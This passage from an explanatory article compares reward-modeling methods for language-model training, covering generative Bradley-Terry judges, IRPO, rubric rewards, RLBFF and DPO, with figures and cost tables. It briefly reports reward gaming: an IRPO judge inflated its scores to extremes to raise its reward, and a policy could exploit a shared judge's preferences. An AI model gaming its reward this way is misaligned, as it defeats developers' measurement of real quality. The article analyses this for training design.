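Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, have the judge write its thoughts about an answer and then respond to a question such as "Is this response good?" The probability of "Yes" is the answer's strength. Because the judge could have written many different thoughts, the method averages this probability over several samples. With $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ for the two averages, the chance that A wins is

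$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\bar p_A}{\bar p_A + \bar p_B}$$

This is Bradley and Terry's original formula, with the two averages as the strengths. An ordinary reward model computes each strength directly, but here the strengths depend on thoughts that the preference data don't contain. If the label favours A, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\frac{\bar p_B}{\bar p_A + \bar p_B}\left(\nabla \ln \bar p_A - \nabla \ln \bar p_B\right)$$

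The fraction is the probability that the judge currently assigns to the wrong result, so pairs the judge gets wrong have more influence, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The bracket changes both the final verdict and the thoughts that led to it. If two thoughts about A led to "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, they get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so training reinforces the more favourable thought three times as strongly as the other. For B, training makes favourable thoughts less likely.

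On Llama 3.2 3B, this method reached 70.5 per cent accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness and 81.6 per cent on maths, compared with 69.2 and 77.2 per cent for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Without the fraction, its accuracy fell to 59.1 and 62.1 per cent. The 1.3-point gain on helpfulness and harmlessness is small for a judge that may write 1,000 tokens about each answer. People had labelled the conversations used in that test, and Feng and colleagues measured only the judge's accuracy, without training a policy on it.

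They also found that judges trained with plain GRPO, which rewards only a correct choice, did much worse than ordinary Bradley-Terry models. Model size may explain why Meta saw gains and they did not. The judges here had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Meta's training helped its 32-billion-parameter judge but not its small one.

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, put the Bradley-Terry formula into GRPO's reward. The judge writes several critiques of each answer in a human-labelled pair, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. In the first version, the reward for a critique of the winner was the average Bradley-Terry probability that its score beats the loser's scores:

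$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma\left(s_i^{\text{winner}} - s_j^{\text{loser}}\right)$$

If the loser's scores are 5 and 6, a score of 7 for the winner gets a reward of 0.81 and a score of 10 gets 0.99, so the judge can always increase its reward by exaggerating the difference, even when the answers are nearly equal. In training, its scores moved to 0 and 10, and its average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks was 68.3 per cent, below the untrained model's 71.8.

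The version that worked best gives a critique of the winner a reward of 1 if its score is above the median of the loser's scores, and −1 otherwise. Scores of 7 and 10 now earn the same reward if both are above that median. Accuracy rose to 75.1 per cent, and to 78.7 per cent when the judge combined eight scores for each answer. This version still scores answers separately and compares the scores, but it no longer uses the Bradley-Terry probability.

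Scoring answers one at a time takes less computation during policy training than comparing them in pairs. With eight answers per prompt, Song and colleagues' judge makes eight evaluations, while the pairwise judge they used as a baseline makes 32 comparisons. In GRPO training with a 7-billion-parameter model, their judge led to 57.3 per cent accuracy on MMLU-Pro and 43.3 per cent on GPQA, compared with 56.4 and 41.0 per cent for the pairwise judge. The pairwise results came from an earlier paper, so small differences in the set-up could account for the gap.

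### Written criteria

A rubric breaks the judge's task into smaller questions. For the note to the neighbour, it might contain three criteria: the note makes a polite request (weight 5), mentions when the barking happens (3) and stays under 100 words (2). With $s_k$ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ for the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

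A polite note of 130 words that mentions the time earns 0.8. Unlike with a Bradley-Terry score, the developer can see why it lost 0.2 and can change the weight if the penalty seems too harsh.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this formula with GRPO on science and maths questions. OpenAI's o3 wrote a reference solution and then the criteria, some about facts and others about reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge checked answers against the criteria. Rubric rewards gave a higher average result than rewards based on the final answer alone or on a single score the judge gave by comparing the answer with the reference solution.

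The researchers also report gains of 5.4 to 8.4 percentage points over checking final answers, but those gains come from a fuller method in which the policy also revises its best answer using the criteria that answer failed.

A rubric rewards only what its criteria cover. Bi and colleagues reduce this problem by giving full reward to any solution that meets all the factual criteria, even if its reasoning is unexpected. Open-ended writing has no such safeguard. The three criteria above give no credit for a joke that wins the neighbour over, and they may not penalise a veiled threat.

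Short rubrics also produce ties. Four equally weighted criteria allow only five different rewards, so any group of eight answers contains at least one tie. If all eight meet every criterion, the policy stops learning from the rubric. This limits how far the policy can exploit the reward, but it also prevents further improvement.

Developers usually have another AI model write the criteria, because each prompt needs its own. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for rubrics over opaque preference scores but warns that generated criteria may look sensible while missing the facts and likely mistakes of a particular task. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric reward with two others, one from programs that check explicit requirements, such as a word limit, and one from a judge that scores overall quality and can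 credit things the rubric omits. The rubric and programs are written once per prompt and reused for every answer.

How the criteria are written can strongly affect training. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), the reward of a 4-billion-parameter policy rose by 150 to 160 per cent with the paper's rubrics, but only 10 to 20 per cent with simpler generated ones. A faster rise in reward doesn't prove that the answers are better, especially when the rubrics differ, but the policy trained with the paper's rubrics also did better on a separate benchmark.

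The choice of judge can also bias an evaluation in favour of rubrics. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a GRPO set-up with three to five weighted criteria per prompt and eight answers per group. The same Qwen3.6 model supplied the training rewards and judged the final benchmarks, so the policy could have scored higher by learning that model's preferences.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, has the closest comparison between written criteria and a Bradley-Terry model. The researchers extracted yes-or-no principles, such as clarity or accuracy, from people's written comments on about 40,000 pairs of answers. They trained one model to respond "Yes" or "No" immediately when given an answer and a principle, and another to reason first. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For comparison, they trained a Bradley-Terry model on preferences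 for the same prompts and answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| Principles, without reasoning | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Principles, with reasoning | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness. Part of the lead on these benchmarks comes from telling the model which principle each question tests. When the researchers gave the faster model "accuracy of information" as the principle for every question, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9 per cent, closer to the Bradley-Terry model's.

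PrincipleBench also covers qualities such as relevance and avoiding repetition, and the reasoning model scored lowest on it. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models focus too much on correctness. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning model also scored lower than the Bradley-Terry model on the benchmark's accuracy questions, with 84.0 per cent against 91.5 per cent.

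The win rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on Arena-Hard 2.0 rose from 44.0 to 55.6 per cent after GRPO training with the reasoning model as the reward. The experiment didn't include a policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model as its reward, so it can't show which reward was better for training.

### Training on the pairs themselves

Direct preference optimisation removes both the separate reward model and the sampling of answers during training. It starts from the earlier formula for the best possible policy under the usual RLHF objective. Solving that formula for the score gives

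$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap between two scores. Putting that gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference model. For a pair in which the judge prefers A, it is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

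The Bradley-Terry model still applies, but its scores come from the policy's own probabilities. Suppose the judge gives note A a soft label of 0.75, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss, adapted to soft labels, is lowest when the policy's odds of writing A instead of B are $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times the reference model's. If both notes have 100 tokens, this takes an average change of only about 6 per cent in each token's probability.

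This method needs few resources, because the judge labels the pairs once and training uses only the policy and the reference model. But the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. If the policy starts to open every note with "Warmest greetings" and no pair contains that phrase, no label can correct it. A Bradley-Terry model would still score the policy's new notes, though it might score the phrase wrongly.

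Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Mahan and colleagues cite studies in which training offline on fixed pairs did worse than training online on new answers from the current policy. One of those studies used AI feedback. But when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, even those with good reward models did only about as well as policies trained with direct preference optimisation on the same data. Neither comparison involved GRPO, whose larger groups might change the result.

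Online direct preference optimisation lies between the two. The current policy writes new pairs of responses, a judge or reward model labels them, and the policy trains on the labelled pairs. This keeps the simple loss but again requires sampling and labelling during training. According to Mahan and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 combined online direct preference optimisation with a separate reward model.

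### What developers use now

DeepSeek used a scalar reward model for general prompts in R1 and a judge with rubrics in V3.2. The data-labelling company Kili Technology reports that for V4, released in 2026, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative one on tasks that are hard to verify. The company says this reduced the need for human labels but still required evaluation data based on rubrics. DeepSeek still used GRPO, along with supervised fine-tuning, to train separate V4 experts for different fields, then combined their skills in a single model.

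The developers of Beam, another 2026 model, also used a reward model that writes out its verdicts. Nvidia and Xiaomi still used scalar preference models in 2025, for Nemotron-Cascade and MiMo-VL, and researchers such as Baldo and colleagues still trained policies on them in October 2026. These examples suggest a move towards judges that reason, but they are too few to show what most leading developers do.

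### When a Bradley-Terry model is still the better choice

Speed is the clearest reason to keep a Bradley-Terry model. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, scalar models took less than 0.1 seconds per task and reasoning models took more than 10. At those rates, scoring the 512,000 answers in the run described earlier one at a time would take less than 15 hours with a scalar model and more than 59 days with a reasoning model. More processors would shorten both times but not change the ratio.

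The number of evaluations matters as well. For a group of eight answers, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Evaluations per group | What each evaluation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 8 | One pass, with no text to write |
| Direct rating from 1 to 10 | 8 | One pass through the judge |
| Reasoning judge, one answer at a time | 8 | A written assessment |
| Reasoning judge, each answer against one random answer, both orders | 14 | A written comparison |
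| Reasoning judge, every pair in both orders | 56 | A written comparison |
| Rubric with four criteria, checked separately | 32 | A yes-or-no verdict |
| Offline direct preference optimisation | 0 | Nothing, because the labels already exist |

A Bradley-Terry model therefore suits large groups, repeated training runs and best-of-N sampling. It also makes a slow, expensive judge practical, because the pairs are labelled only once. A developer can have the strongest available model reason at length about each pair, show it the pair in both orders and average several verdicts.

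A Bradley-Terry model is also useful for qualities that are hard to write down. A reader may know which of two stories is funnier without being able to list what makes it so, and the model can learn from that choice. This is a reason to prefer it to rubrics alone, but not to a judge that compares the policy's answers directly, unless those comparisons take too much compute or the preferences come from people.

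When prompts are unfamiliar or an answer's quality depends on a chain of reasoning, the evidence instead favours a strong reasoning judge, if the developer can afford one.
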